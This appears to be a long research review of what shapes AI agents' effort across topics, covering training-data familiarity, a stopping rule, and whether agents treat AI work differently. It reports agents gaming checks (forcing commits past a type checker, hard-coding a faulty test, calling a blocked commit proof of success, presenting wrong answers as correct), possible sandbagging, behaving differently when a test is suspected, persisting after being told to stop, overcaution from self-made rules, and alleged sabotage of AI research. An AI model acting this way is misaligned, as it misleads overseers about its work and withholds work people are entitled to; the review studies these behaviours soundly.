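Early research on training-data density measured how accurate models were, not how much work they did. Razeghi and colleagues (2022), reviewed in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), found that models did arithmetic more accurately with numbers that appeared often in their pretraining data. Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that models answered factual questions more accurately when more pretraining documents supported the answer. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) extends this result to search tools. McCoy and colleagues (2023) found that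 models did better when the correct answer was a likely string of words and when the task was common.

OpenAI hid the reasoning of its model o1 but reported how many tokens the reasoning took, which made the model's effort measurable. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the 2023 tests on o1. In all four tasks where they varied the probability of the answer, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was an unlikely string. They also compared common and rare versions of five tasks. Decoding a cipher that shifts each letter by 12 places took far more tokens than decoding the common 13-place version. Forming acronyms from the second letter of each word took far more tokens than using the first letter, even though o1 was almost equally accurate on both (99.9% and 100%). In the other three pairs, the token counts were almost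 the same.

In *Performative Thinking?* (2025), Palod, Stechly and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on 500,000 mazes from one generator, together with the steps a standard search algorithm takes to solve each one. The number of steps gave them an exact measure of the work each maze required. On new mazes from the same generator, the length of the model's reasoning roughly followed this number, but on some other kinds of maze it did not. The model solved only 5 of 100 grids with no walls, and on some of these grids it kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

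Palod and colleagues conclude that the length of reasoning reflects a problem's distance from the training data. Their results support the narrower claim that length stops correlating with difficulty when the problem is unfamiliar. If research agents behave similarly, their effort on subjects with little training data could be erratic instead of consistently low.

### Familiar code in disguise

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the best-controlled test, because it changed how familiar a task looked and kept the task the same. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from popular open-source projects. The researchers first tested the models without access to the code. Each model recalled task-specific details in more than 65% of cases, and parts of the actual fix or its tests in more than 18%.

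The researchers then disguised the projects. They reworded the bug reports and renamed each project's own files, classes and functions, so a class called QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. They also reordered definitions within files and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. A translation layer converted the new names in the agent's commands back to the originals. The researchers checked that each reordered or rewritten project still contained the bug and otherwise passed its tests.

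| Model and tasks | Actions, original | Actions, disguised | Solved, original | Solved, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 20.5 | 33.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3 | 19.8 | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 46.2 | 99.8 | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 most-leaked tasks) | 51.0 | 92.4 | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks newer than the model | 15.8 | 17.1 | 17.3% | 17.3% |

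Disguising the familiar tasks raised the number of actions by 62% to 116%. In the two models whose actions the researchers sorted by type, more than 80% of the extra actions went to exploring the code. On one bug in the web framework Django, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, and submitted the same fix both times. The new names caused most of the increase. Rewording the bug report barely changed the number of actions the two OpenAI models took, but it increased DeepSeek's by a third.

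The last row of the table suggests that the disguise added work mainly by removing familiarity, not because calling a query a ledger would confuse any newcomer. On tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release, the disguise increased the model's actions by only 8%, compared with 76% on the familiar tasks. If confusing names account for an 8% increase on both sets, losing familiarity multiplied the work by about 1.6. This control is limited because it covers a single model, which failed most of the newer tasks in either form and may have had no workable approach to them even without the disguise.

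So familiarity reduced effort here, but by a factor far smaller than twenty. In these tasks, a bug report describes the problem and the agent has to find where to fix it. An agent writing an open-ended report also has to decide which questions to ask.

### Searching on obscure subjects

An agent that knows little about a subject has more to gain from looking things up. *Think Before You Link* (2026) tested models on matching names in a text to the right entries in a knowledge base. Retrieved documents raised one model's accuracy by 3.8 percentage points on the full set and by 18.8 points on a set of rare entries.

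Models do not necessarily search more where searching would help more. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-4B a search tool and asked it questions about obscure people and things. The model answered only 29% correctly but almost never searched. The probability that its reply would open with a tool call was nearly the same regardless of the subject's fame, measured by Wikipedia page views.

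They then altered the model's internal activity in a direction that makes tool calls more likely. The model made most of the additional searches on obscure questions that it could not answer, and accuracy rose to 56% at about 1.1 searches per question. Its internal state therefore contained some information about which questions needed a search, but the model made little use of it by default. Obscure subjects require more effort than famous ones, so equal effort on both leaves too little for the obscure ones. This is the closest evidence to a direct measurement of how training-data density affects effort across topics, though it comes from a small model and from questions that a single search can often settle.

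Search rates in products also vary by subject. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that prompts about travel led to searches more often than prompts about health. Training-data density may explain little of this difference, because a model cannot rely on what it learned about fares and opening hours, which change. The paper also found that, given the same 1,000 prompts, OpenAI's GPT searched on 14% and Anthropic's Claude on 83%.

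### Human languages with little text

Researchers can ask the same question in a language with plenty of training text and in one with little. *mmPISA-bench* (2026) did this in 43 languages at a fixed effort setting and found that output length varied systematically. Part of the variation comes from how models divide text into tokens. For Claude, the questions took 2.71 times as many tokens in Thai as in English, and the output 2.01 times as many. If Claude reasoned in Thai, the longer output could contain less reasoning than the English output. For GPT, input length predicted output length less well, so tokenisation explains less of the difference.

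Other results are mixed. *EfficientXLang* (2025) found that models used fewer tokens when they reasoned in languages other than English, including languages well represented in training data, such as Chinese and Russian. On harder problems, the models lost accuracy in Hindi. *PluraMath* (2026) found no substantial difference in reasoning length between well-represented and underrepresented languages. At some difficulty levels, models wrote less in the underrepresented ones, probably because they failed to reach a solution. This would be consistent with agents stopping early on subjects with little training data, but the best models showed almost no difference.

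### Common and obscure programming languages

Programming languages also differ greatly in how much public code is written in them. Wu, Anderson and Guha (2026), in *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing*, gave five models problems in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml, and controlled for difficulty. Token use differed starkly between languages, in a pattern consistent across models. In unfamiliar languages, agents repeatedly wrote code that would not compile, and sometimes worked out a solution in Python first.

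Dan Luu, a programmer, compared many more languages on much larger jobs in a 2026 blog post. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex received the published specification for the zstd compression format and had to write a complete decoder in an assigned language. They had no internet access and did not see the tests. In a second experiment, agents rebuilt Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. They could see one set of tests, and Luu scored their work on another. Most Pandoc runs at the highest effort setting took more than twelve hours.

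Luu reports cost instead of token counts and shows per-language results only in graphs. A zstd decoder cost about $20. In both experiments, agents working in popular languages tended to produce more correct programs at lower cost, though Luu calls the correlation for zstd weak to moderate. Relatively obscure languages tended to do poorly, including J, a very terse language that had looked the most efficient in another programmer's earlier comparison, where it averaged 70 tokens per program. That comparison counted tokens in tiny finished programs, but on a large job most of an agent's work goes into getting the program right.

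A language's result can depend on a single mistake. At the medium setting, 36 of 40 zstd decoders in Clojure failed tests because the agents used a conversion that breaks on byte values above 127. At the highest setting, only 5 of 40 failed for this reason, and Clojure did much better on Pandoc. Luu had more than 100 faults in the test setup fixed, expects that others remain, and warns against drawing conclusions about any one language from two tasks.

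The agents thus tended to put more effort into obscure languages and get worse results, whereas an agent that worked hardest on what it knew would have put less effort into them. But Luu's agents never had to work out what to investigate next, because the zstd specification and the Pandoc tests defined what the program must do. A research agent given only a topic name has no such list, so knowing little about the topic could still make it stop early.

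### Text and practice

Luu suspects that AI companies give models little or no reinforcement-learning practice in obscure languages. Popular languages probably have both more public code and more of this practice, so comparing popular and obscure languages cannot separate the effects of code and practice.

The density of pretraining data should make effort vary by subject, even between two reports of the same kind, while the amount of practice on each type of task should make it vary by task type and by what the training rewarded. An agent with long practice in repairing software and little in writing reports might keep working on a bug in a rarely used library, yet stop early on a report about a famous library.

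Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained copies of two models on 3,000 problems from each of six fields. Performance in maths, code and science improved even when the training problems came from other fields. Performance on logic puzzles, predicting a program's output and reading tables improved mainly with training on the same kind of problem. The researchers suggest that the models' pretraining data contained much more maths, code and science, though they did not measure how much.

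When each copy of the model was trained on a single field, answers grew longer in maths and science, shrank in code, logic and tables, and stayed about the same length for predicting a program's output. More training on a subject therefore does not by itself lead to more effort on it.

Experiments on agents also support the training-data explanation. In *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026), one training method led a small model to increasingly answer without its tools while its training accuracy rose. Another method, which assigned credit differently, preserved tool use. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) found that practice made an agent better at checking its work and recovering from errors while slightly shortening its runs, and *ASTRA* (2026) found almost no change in the number of steps. Persistence can also carry over to new tasks. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) trained a model in generated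 environments that averaged about 60 turns, and the model then completed unrelated tasks of 1,147 to 1,825 turns.

### What else varies with density

Outsiders cannot count the documents a commercial model was trained on, so researchers mostly rely on proxies such as Wikipedia page views or the popularity of a programming language. Those measures also reflect how much people care about a subject. More is written about a country's main source of electricity than about a minor one, and a report on the main source may deserve more pages. An agent that put more work into that report could be judging the subject's importance correctly.

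Well-covered subjects also have more on the web to find. *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026) found that a brand's popularity predicted whether AI search products named it, with search on or off. With Google's Gemini the relationship was weaker in answers that used search, but Gemini chose when to search, so the comparison is not controlled. Many of the same names are prominent both in a model's memory and on the web. Search tools can add to the problem, since *With Argus Eyes* found that they miss material on some rare subjects. An agent may open three pages on peat fires because its search tool returned only three useful ones.

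Familiar subjects also tend to be easier, so a correlation between density and effort could come from importance, available sources or ease, even if density itself had no effect. Disguising the code avoided this problem by holding the task fixed. Researchers who train their own models can go further and set how often a task appears in the pretraining data, as *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) did to study learning. Neither method has yet shown whether an agent writes a longer report on tidal power because its training data contained more about the subject.

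## The case that agents work less where success looks unlikely

An agent that finds only pages with little detail on peat fires may stop because it has no more questions, or because it expects the next ten pages to be no better. If an agent's effort depends on how likely success looks, it will spend an hour on a topic where it seems to be making progress and three minutes on one where it doesn't.

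### The stopping rule

The view treats an agent as if it followed a rule for when to stop. The agent keeps working as long as

$$\Delta p \times V > c$$

Here Δp is how much the next piece of work would raise the chance of success, V is the value of success, and c measures the tokens or time the work would take, or the opportunities it would displace. The idea is older than language models. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, cites versions of it by Herbert Simon in 1956 and by Russell and Wefald in 1991, who asked when another step of computation is worth taking.

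Suppose an agent gains 100 units for a good report on either of two topics, gains nothing for a bad one, and loses 1 unit for every three minutes of work. It should then continue as long as the next three minutes would raise its chance of success by more than one percentage point. On tidal power, the first three minutes raise it by 10 points, and each later block adds 90% as much as the block before. The 22nd block still adds 1.09 points but the 23rd would add only 0.98, so the agent stops after 66 minutes. On peat fires, the first block adds 1.1 points and the second would add 0.99, so the agent stops after three minutes. The agent therefore works 22 times as long on tidal power, even though a good report on either topic is worth the same.

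Other starting points, with everything else unchanged, give these results:

| Gain from the first three minutes (percentage points) | Time worked | Final chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66 minutes | 90% |
| 5 | 48 minutes | 41% |
| 2.5 | 27 minutes | 15% |
| 1.25 | 9 minutes | 3% |
| 1.1 | 3 minutes | 1% |

When the prospects of a promising topic are halved, the agent spends about a quarter less time on it. Near the threshold, a drop from 1.25 to 1.1 points reduces the time by two thirds. A twentyfold gap in effort can therefore result from a smaller gap in prospects, and a small misjudgement of a borderline topic can determine whether the agent works on it at all.

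The rule depends on how fast the chance of success is rising, not on how high it is. If the first three minutes raise the chance of answering a simple question correctly to 98%, the agent should stop there too, because more work could add almost nothing. Effort should therefore be low on easy tasks, highest on hard tasks where more work substantially improves the chance of success, and low on hopeless ones. An agent that looks only one step ahead will also stop too soon when progress comes late. If the useful documents on peat fires sit in an archive that takes twenty minutes to find, each of the first few blocks of work will seem worthless.

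These results are evidence about tractability only if V, the value the agent attaches to a task, stays fixed. An agent that valued one topic more would work longer on it even with the same chance of success, and that would be a preference.

An agent could follow the rule closely without ever estimating its chances of success. Training that rewards correct answers and penalises token use can produce the same pattern, because a model that quits early on problems it never solves uses fewer tokens without losing any reward for correct answers.

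### How reasoning length tracks difficulty

Most measurements of effort against difficulty come from single answers without tools. In *OckBench*, Du, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave many models the same 200 problems in maths, coding and science, and counted the tokens in each answer. They measured difficulty by the pass rate, the share of attempts that solved a problem. Across nine settings of OpenAI's models, token use generally rose as the pass rate fell. On problems that the models rarely solved, it varied widely and was often large, whereas the stopping rule predicts that it should fall again on hopeless problems.

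Google's Gemini models behaved differently. On 200 problems ordered by difficulty, Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 20,000 tokens for most problems, then jumped to its output limit at about the 195th. The smaller Gemini 3 Flash jumped to its limit at about the 150th. Neither the steady output nor the jump looks like a model adjusting its effort to its chance of success.

A comparison within one model family also goes against the view. Qwen3.5-9B solved 21.5% of the problems and averaged 116,200 tokens, more than four times the 26,200 averaged by the largest Qwen3.5 model, which solved 67.5%.

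OckBench provides limited evidence about giving up because of how its problems were chosen. Du and colleagues kept only problems that their initial set of models solved between 10% and 90% of the time, which removed most of the hopeless ones. From the remaining problems, they picked those on which models differed most in token use, so the spread between models is larger than it would be on a random sample.

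In *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) controlled difficulty directly instead of estimating it. They wrote 40 tasks, ten each in maths, science, language and code, and made 30 variants of each, repeating the same operation more times in each successive variant. In one task the model updates a small grid of numbers by a fixed rule, once in the first variant and thirty times in the last. Ten open-weight models each answered every question eight times. The rank correlation between the number of repetitions and the average length of the reasoning was between 0.875 and 0.995, where 1 would mean length rose at every step.

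Only the weakest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, clearly broke the pattern. Its correlation was 0.15 in code and −0.35 in language, so it tended to write less as the language questions got longer. The other nine models generally kept writing more even as their accuracy fell.

For a second test, Zhang and colleagues built 250 pairs of maths questions, with the two questions in each pair taken from different branches of the subject. Answering two unrelated questions together should take about as much reasoning as answering them separately takes in total. On average, the amount of reasoning for the combined question differed from that total by 32% to 53%, depending on the model. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 used about 300 more tokens on a squaring question than on one that required summing and then squaring, and it was less accurate on the simpler question.

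The mismatch seems wasteful. The researchers sampled several correct answers to the separate questions and to the combined question, picked the sets in which the combined answer's length was closest to the sum of the separate answers' lengths, and trained four small models on them. This raised the smallest model's average score on six benchmarks from 47.6% to 52.4%, while the same training on randomly chosen correct answers raised it only to 49.3%. A model that already gave each question the work it needed would have had less to gain.

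### Overthinking and underthinking

Researchers say a model overthinks when it keeps reasoning after it has stopped helping, and underthinks when it stops or changes course too early. Overthinking is the better-documented fault on easy problems. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reports that work from 2024 found models reasoning redundantly after they reached an answer, particularly on simpler problems. Developers have since built tools that decide for the model how much to reason. Some choose beforehand whether it should reason at all, some set a fixed budget, and some cut the reasoning off partway.

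Agents can also do too much work on easy tasks. Researchers put Gemini 3.5 Flash in a container, an isolated workspace for running software, and asked what the container was for. Gemini explored far more than the question required, averaging 13.6 steps and taking up to 80 in some runs. DeepSeek v4 Pro averaged 4.9 steps on the same question. Under the stopping rule, Gemini must have either placed a high value on extra detail or put almost no penalty on taking more steps.

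The block-tower experiments by Everitt and colleagues give an example of underthinking, since another measurement would have raised the models' chance of success with little extra effort.

### Failures that run long

If a model quits when success looks unlikely, its failed attempts should tend to be short. Wang tested this with published records of people and models working on the same puzzles. In the main test, solvers had to work out a visual rule and apply it to a grid. People who solved a puzzle worked on it about 27% longer, on average, than people who failed at the same puzzle. The models' failed attempts were about twice as long as their successful ones.

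Part of the models' gap in length between failed and successful attempts arises because models take longer on hard puzzles and also fail them more often. With the puzzle held fixed, the ratio of the length of failed attempts to that of successful ones was still about 1.9 times as high for models as for people. A test of intuitive reasoning gave a similar result. A test of logical relations was less clear, because each model made only five to eight mistakes and the analyses disagreed on whether models' failed attempts were longer or shorter than their successful ones.

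Each model tried each puzzle only once, so for any one puzzle Wang compared models that solved it with different models that didn't. The failures may be longer because weaker models write more, as the small Qwen model did in OckBench. Repeated attempts by one model would show whether its own failures run longer than its successes.

On the visual puzzles, failed attempts contained more hedges, such as "wait" and "actually", than successful attempts of the same length. If those words are signs of doubt, the doubt didn't lead the models to stop.

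In *Knowing When to Quit*, Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested whether models give up at all. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, and made it harder by going from three numbers to eight. Five open-weight models almost never declined a puzzle unprompted, even with so many numbers that Qwen3-8B got more than 65% wrong. Prompting them to admit defeat made some models decline slightly more often, but gpt-oss-120b still never did. When Qwen3-32B attempted a puzzle beyond its ability, it used two to three times as many tokens as when it declined one.

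A model that never refuses can still give up by presenting a wrong answer as a right one. In 57% to 68% of the failures, depending on difficulty, the reasoning looked sound but contained an error such as a slip in arithmetic or a number used twice. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 had to make 0.3 from 1, 5, 6, 8 and 9. After several attempts, it offered an expression equal to 0.6 and claimed it equaled 0.3. Such an answer ends the work just as a refusal would, but a log records it as a finished run. A research agent might similarly return a page of confident generalities.

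Guan and colleagues trace the lack of refusals to how developers train models. Standard training gives a correct answer 1 and anything else 0, so a wrong answer scores the same as an honest refusal. They changed the scores to +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If the chance of success is p, an attempt then scores 2p − 1 on average, which is higher than the 0 for a refusal only when p is above one half. They also trained the model on failed attempts in which they had replaced the final answer with an admission of failure and a summary of the progress so far.

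By their measure, futile reasoning fell from 65.5% to 7.0% in Qwen3-8B and from 78.6% to 1.0% in Qwen3-14B, while accuracy held up. Training can therefore greatly change when the same model stops. Most of the models in these tests appear not to have learned to quit because nobody rewarded them for it, so their persistence is weak evidence of how an agent would behave if its developer had penalized it for using tokens.

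### Giving up on a long repair job

Agents with tools can abandon work. One experiment that shows this came from research on task gaming, which means appearing to complete a task without completing it. The agent had to add a small file to a software project and write a script that blocks any commit (saved change) if the code contains type errors. Type errors are places where the code omits or misstates the kind of data it handles. The prompt told the agent to fix any errors and make sure its own commit passed. The project already contained type errors, so a working script blocked the agent's commit.

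The researchers set the number of errors at 10, 51 or 258 and ran Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model that doesn't reason before it acts, 100 times at each level:

| Type errors in the project | Runs that quit without a commit | Of these, runs with no attempt at repair | Median steps before quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 1 | 56 |
| 51 | 64 | 50 | 20 |
| 258 | 76 | 71 | 17 |

The agent quit in only moderately more runs with 258 errors than with ten. The larger change was that it usually stopped once it had written the script, run the error checker and seen the list, whereas with ten errors it nearly always tried some repairs before quitting. In one run that stopped this way, the agent described the blocked commit as proof that the script worked.

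More errors did not detectably increase cheating. The agent used a workaround to force its commit through in 25, 33 and 22 runs at the three error levels, and the experiment was large enough to detect a change of about 19 percentage points. Honest commits fell from 15 runs to none as the agent gave up instead of fixing the errors.

The researchers then left the 258 errors in place and added a short note on grading to the prompt. When only a clean commit would earn credit, the agent began a genuine repair in 1 run out of 100. When credit would be proportional to the errors fixed, it began one in 41 out of 100. Another 18 of the partial-credit runs ran out of steps in the middle of repairs, compared with 2 without any note. Workarounds stayed at 12 in 100 under both notes. No run completed the task. The code was unchanged, and the agent never received the promised credit.

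The stopping rule accounts for this result well. Suppose the agent has a 98% chance of fixing any given error correctly. Its chance of fixing all of them is 82% for 10 errors, 36% for 51 and about 0.5% for 258. If only a clean commit counts, the agent has almost no chance of getting credit for the long job. If every repair counts, it can expect 98% of the credit for the same work, starting with the first repair. If the agent were simply avoiding big numbers, the note should have made no difference, because it left the number at 258.

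Another possible explanation is that the partial-credit note clarified the task. It mentioned fixed errors directly, and some of the agents that quit had argued that the existing errors were not part of their assignment. The original prompt did tell them to fix errors, but the note may have made that instruction harder to overlook. A researcher could distinguish between the two explanations by adding a sentence that repeats the instruction without promising credit.

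The results of a related experiment fit the rule less well. DeepSeek v4 Pro had to write a program that passed six tests, one of which wrongly required 7 not to be prime. The model wrote special code to satisfy the faulty test more often when the score was all or nothing than when an honest program earned partial credit. The amount of partial credit made no difference. If the model had weighed the value of an honest result, the amount should have mattered, so it may have responded only to whether an honest program would score zero.

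The same research also included a case where success should have had almost no value. DeepSeek v4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash were trying to make a chart program run in under 150 milliseconds and had come close. They then received a message that nobody would keep the changes and no more work was necessary. Both models often carried on. In one record, DeepSeek considered stopping, noted that it was very near the target and decided to try once more. Being close to the target seems to have influenced it more than whether reaching the target was worth anything.

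### A forbidden shortcut

In November 2026, Goodhart Labs, a group that tests how AI agents cheat, reported an unrequested change in effort by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The group gave the model hard mental arithmetic problems to work through in its own reasoning. Some runs included a shortcut to the answer that the model was forbidden to use, while others had no shortcut.

| | Shortcut present but forbidden | Shortcut absent |
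|---|---|---|
| Runs | 17 | 19 |
| Stopped within three minutes | 12 (71%) | 6 (32%) |
| Mean working time | 3.9 minutes | 12.3 minutes |

The honest route was equally long in both conditions, but the average run was about a third as long when the forbidden shortcut was available. If the means cover all the runs, the early stops don't explain the whole difference. Among runs that lasted more than three minutes, the 13 where the shortcut was unavailable must have averaged more than 16 minutes, while the five where it was available can't have averaged much more than 13.

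The evidence is thin. If the shortcut had no effect on early stopping, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 0.04 by Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. If one more of the 17 runs had lasted beyond three minutes, that probability would have been about 0.09. Goodhart Labs also found no effect on easy problems and mixed results on other tasks. If there were no real effect, the chance of at least one result this strong in five independent comparisons would be about one in five.

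Two things could explain why the effect is absent on easy problems. A shortcut saves little work when the problem is quick to solve without it, so it should have little influence. Or the model may finish an easy problem before it has time to give up.

Goodhart Labs distinguishes this behaviour from sandbagging, in which an agent deliberately does worse than it could, for instance to make its developer think it less capable. A model hiding its skill at arithmetic would have reason to underperform on easy problems as well as hard ones, whether or not a shortcut was available. Early stopping that appears only when the work is long and an easier way is off limits looks more like giving up. The timings can't prove which of the two occurred, because both would produce a short run with no correct answer, and sandbagging depends on the agent's purpose, which working time doesn't reveal.

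Perceived tractability does not obviously explain the result either. A forbidden shortcut doesn't change the chance of succeeding by honest work, so Δp should be the same in both conditions, and the rule can fit the finding only through its other terms. The agent might give more weight to the effort of long honest work when it could get an answer in seconds, or it might value an answer less when anyone could get it by the shortcut. Nobody has measured either effect, and a rule with two free terms can fit almost any result.

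The model may also have seen the shortcut as a sign that it was being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment by Goodhart Labs on a different task that tempts the model to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

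Fable 5.2 therefore behaves differently when it has reason to think someone is testing it, and a forbidden shortcut in plain view strongly suggests a test. The experiment measured cheating, not working time, so it doesn't show that the model also works less when it suspects a test. A researcher could check this by adding the line about a benchmark to arithmetic problems with no shortcut. If the runs became shorter, suspicion of a test would be enough to explain the result.

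### A judgement or a surface cue

An agent that stops when it sees 258 errors could be judging that the job is too long for its abilities, or it could be reacting to the large number without assessing the work. These explanations predict different behavior when the number is misleading. If a job looks long but is short, an agent that assesses whether it can do the work should persist, while one that reacts to the number should quit.

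The type-error experiment can't separate these explanations, because each error took roughly one changed line to fix, so the amount of work rose with the number of errors. The researchers who ran the experiment favour the reflex explanation, noting that the agent never used the list of errors to estimate the work, although it had everything it needed to do so. This is limited evidence for a model that doesn't reason in writing before it acts, since it could have made an estimate without writing it down.

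The agent may have underestimated its chance of success. In one of the partial-credit runs, it rewrote whole files instead of correcting errors one by one, and the number of reported errors fell from 258 to 1 within 43 steps. The remaining one was a syntax error, which can hide others from the checker, so the true count may have been higher. Even so, the run got much further than the many that stopped after about 17 steps without trying.

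A better test would separate the number of errors an agent sees from the work needed to fix them. One faulty definition that much of a program depends on can cause hundreds of errors, all of which a single edit removes. Researchers could give one group of agents a project with 258 errors from one cause and another group a project with 258 unrelated errors. They could also show the errors ten at a time without a total. If agents gave up based on the number displayed rather than the work required, they would be responding to a surface cue.

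There is a hint of this in how Gemini 3.5 Flash handled a long task that never displayed its length. The researchers asked for a setting whose value the agent could find only by following a chain of files, each of which pointed to the next. Gemini kept going even when they extended the chain to 100 files. It discovered the work one file at a time and never saw a number like 258. (It is also a different model on a different task, and one with a habit of exploring, so the contrast with Qwen3-Coder is only suggestive.)

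Sun and colleagues found that models can't reliably choose their own effort setting. This also favours the cue explanation, because a model that can't predict the effort it needs is unlikely to be calculating Δp with any accuracy. The jump from 1 repair in 100 to 41 shows that agents can respond to what their work will earn, but their indifference to the size of partial credit suggests that they respond only coarsely. Telling a model that its effort is futile would test more directly whether its expectations drive its effort.

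Research topics seldom come with a stated chance of success, but other cues could also make success look unlikely. An agent might stop because its first search returns nothing useful, because several pages are behind paywalls, or because the topic is described as "unsolved". Researchers could test this by giving two agents the same topic and the same library of documents, but having one agent's search tool withhold the useful pages until the third query. Both agents would have the material for an equally good report. If the agent with delayed results usually stopped after two searches, the short reports on peat fires might be due more to poor early search results than to any judgement about the subject.

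## The case that agents treat work about AI differently

Topics such as AI consciousness concern the agent writing the report, unlike tidal power or peat fires. If self-relevance affects effort, an agent should do a different amount of work on whether language models can feel pain than on whether crabs can, even when the two questions are equally hard and have equally good sources.

The hypothesis has two versions. In the first, agents do more work on questions about AI minds, such as whether AI systems are conscious or have interests that deserve protection. In the second, agents do less work, or work more cautiously, on tasks that involve building or studying AI systems. Both could be true of the same agent, since a question about AI suffering and a request to speed up a training run have little in common except that both mention AI.

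### Why the subject might matter

Agents may put more effort into work about AI because of how developers shape a model's character. Anthropic trains its Claude models on Claude's Constitution, a written description of how Claude should think and behave. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it suspects a test. If such a description also encourages a model to take questions about its own nature seriously, training on it could lead the model to search longer on those questions than on similar ones about crabs.

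However, the amount of training data on each subject predicts the same result. A model trained on long descriptions of its own character and a great deal of public writing about AI has more material to draw on about AI minds than about crustaceans. Extra effort on AI would be evidence for self-relevance only if it exceeded the model's effort on another subject that its training data covered equally well.

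Agents might put less effort into work about AI for several reasons. Developers restrict some kinds of AI research, and a model that has learned to refuse the restricted kinds may hesitate over permitted work that resembles them. A project's aim may also conflict with values the model learned in training, for example if a researcher asks it to help make a future model less independent. Some AI safety researchers also worry that a model might resist work that would change or replace it.

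Caution differs from low effort because it can either shorten or lengthen a run. An agent that is unsure whether a task is acceptable may refuse after one step, or it may check its work five times. A researcher who expects "more caution" therefore has to say which measure should change and in which direction.

### The accusations of November 2026

The idea that agents hold back on AI work reached a wide audience in November 2026. On November 24, Pietro Schirano, who runs the startup MagicPath, used X to accuse Claude models of trying to sabotage AI research from start to finish. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work* (2026), Schirano had built an add-on called DoNotSabotage that hands AI research to the rival models Astra and Neon. He also said that Claude would admit to a mistake when confronted but would not explain it.

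Two days later, a developer who posts as Astropulse reported the same problem in a post that reached 1.2 million views. According to KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), Astropulse compared a model trained for 24,000 steps under Claude's supervision with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for only 4,000. Gemini then audited the developer's other projects and reported "active decisions" to slow down the tools.

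This is weak evidence that Claude holds back on AI work. The comparison is between two different models, so it can't show that Claude does worse on machine learning than on other work of the same difficulty. With only one training run from each model, the result also depends a lot on chance, because a single bad setting can ruin a run. The auditor was a competitor's model, and a model asked to look for sabotage may be prone to finding it.

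Other programmers on the forum Hacker News offered a more mundane explanation. They wrote that Claude and OpenAI's Codex make equally clumsy decisions once a project moves beyond well-documented topics. If so, the cause is sparse training data, which would often be a problem in new machine-learning research.

On the night of November 27, Edwin Arbus of Anthropic's communications team replied, denying that Anthropic had trained Claude to sabotage work and saying that many of the reports looked like what the company calls overcaution. In long tasks, Claude can stick too rigidly to rules it made up along the way. For example, an agent might decide in the first hour of a project to leave the data-loading code alone, and still be working around it in the tenth hour, when that code has become the main bottleneck. This could easily look to the project's owner like a deliberate attempt to slow the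 work.

According to Arbus, overcaution isn't specific to machine learning. If so, the same fault should appear in long projects unrelated to AI, and removing the self-made rules should fix it. Both predictions can be tested. Arbus recommended that users ask Claude to list these rules and then delete the unnecessary ones. Arbus is a spokesperson for the accused company and so is hardly neutral, but the explanation leads to clearer predictions than the accusation.

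### The limits Anthropic did impose

Users had some reason for suspicion, because Anthropic had secretly limited a model's AI work five months earlier. When the company launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it placed safeguards on requests related to building highly capable AI. *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, gives examples of such requests, including the design of pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure and machine-learning accelerators.

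Anthropic's original system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, listed three ways to make the model less effective on such requests. Prompt modification changes the instructions the model receives. Steering vectors shift its internal activity while it runs. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small part of the model or trains a small addition to it. Users received no notice of these changes, unlike the switches to another model for biology and cybersecurity.

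Anthropic withdrew the hidden safeguards on June 10, after about two days, and Arbus later called them a mistake. Dent (2026) reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* that the safeguards had hampered researchers who used Fable 5 to create competing models. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an earlier version of the document described the initial safeguards. Arbus blamed screenshots of that outdated version for the alarm in November.

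For those two days, an agent could do worse work on AI than on other subjects, even with the same model name and visible prompt. A decision by the developer caused this, so it isn't evidence of whether the model itself treats AI as a special subject. It does show how hard the cause is to identify from outside, because a user would have seen a weak result whether a hidden instruction had made the model do less work or retraining had made it less capable.

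Since then, the safeguards have either blocked a request openly or passed it to another model with a notice. Anthropic's API assigns such refusals the category "frontier_llm", and the company acknowledges that harmless machine-learning work can trigger them.

Fable 5.2 has a different kind of limit, which Anthropic disclosed when it launched the model in November. During training, the company held back progress in the research abilities that could most directly speed up AI development. As a result, Fable 5.2 performs at about the level of the older Opus 5.5 in areas such as kernel optimisation and improving language model architectures. Anthropic says the limit does not cover conventional machine-learning research, agentic programming or interpretability (the study of what happens inside models). KIberblick points out that the boundary is blurry and that users might run into it during work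 they consider ordinary machine learning.

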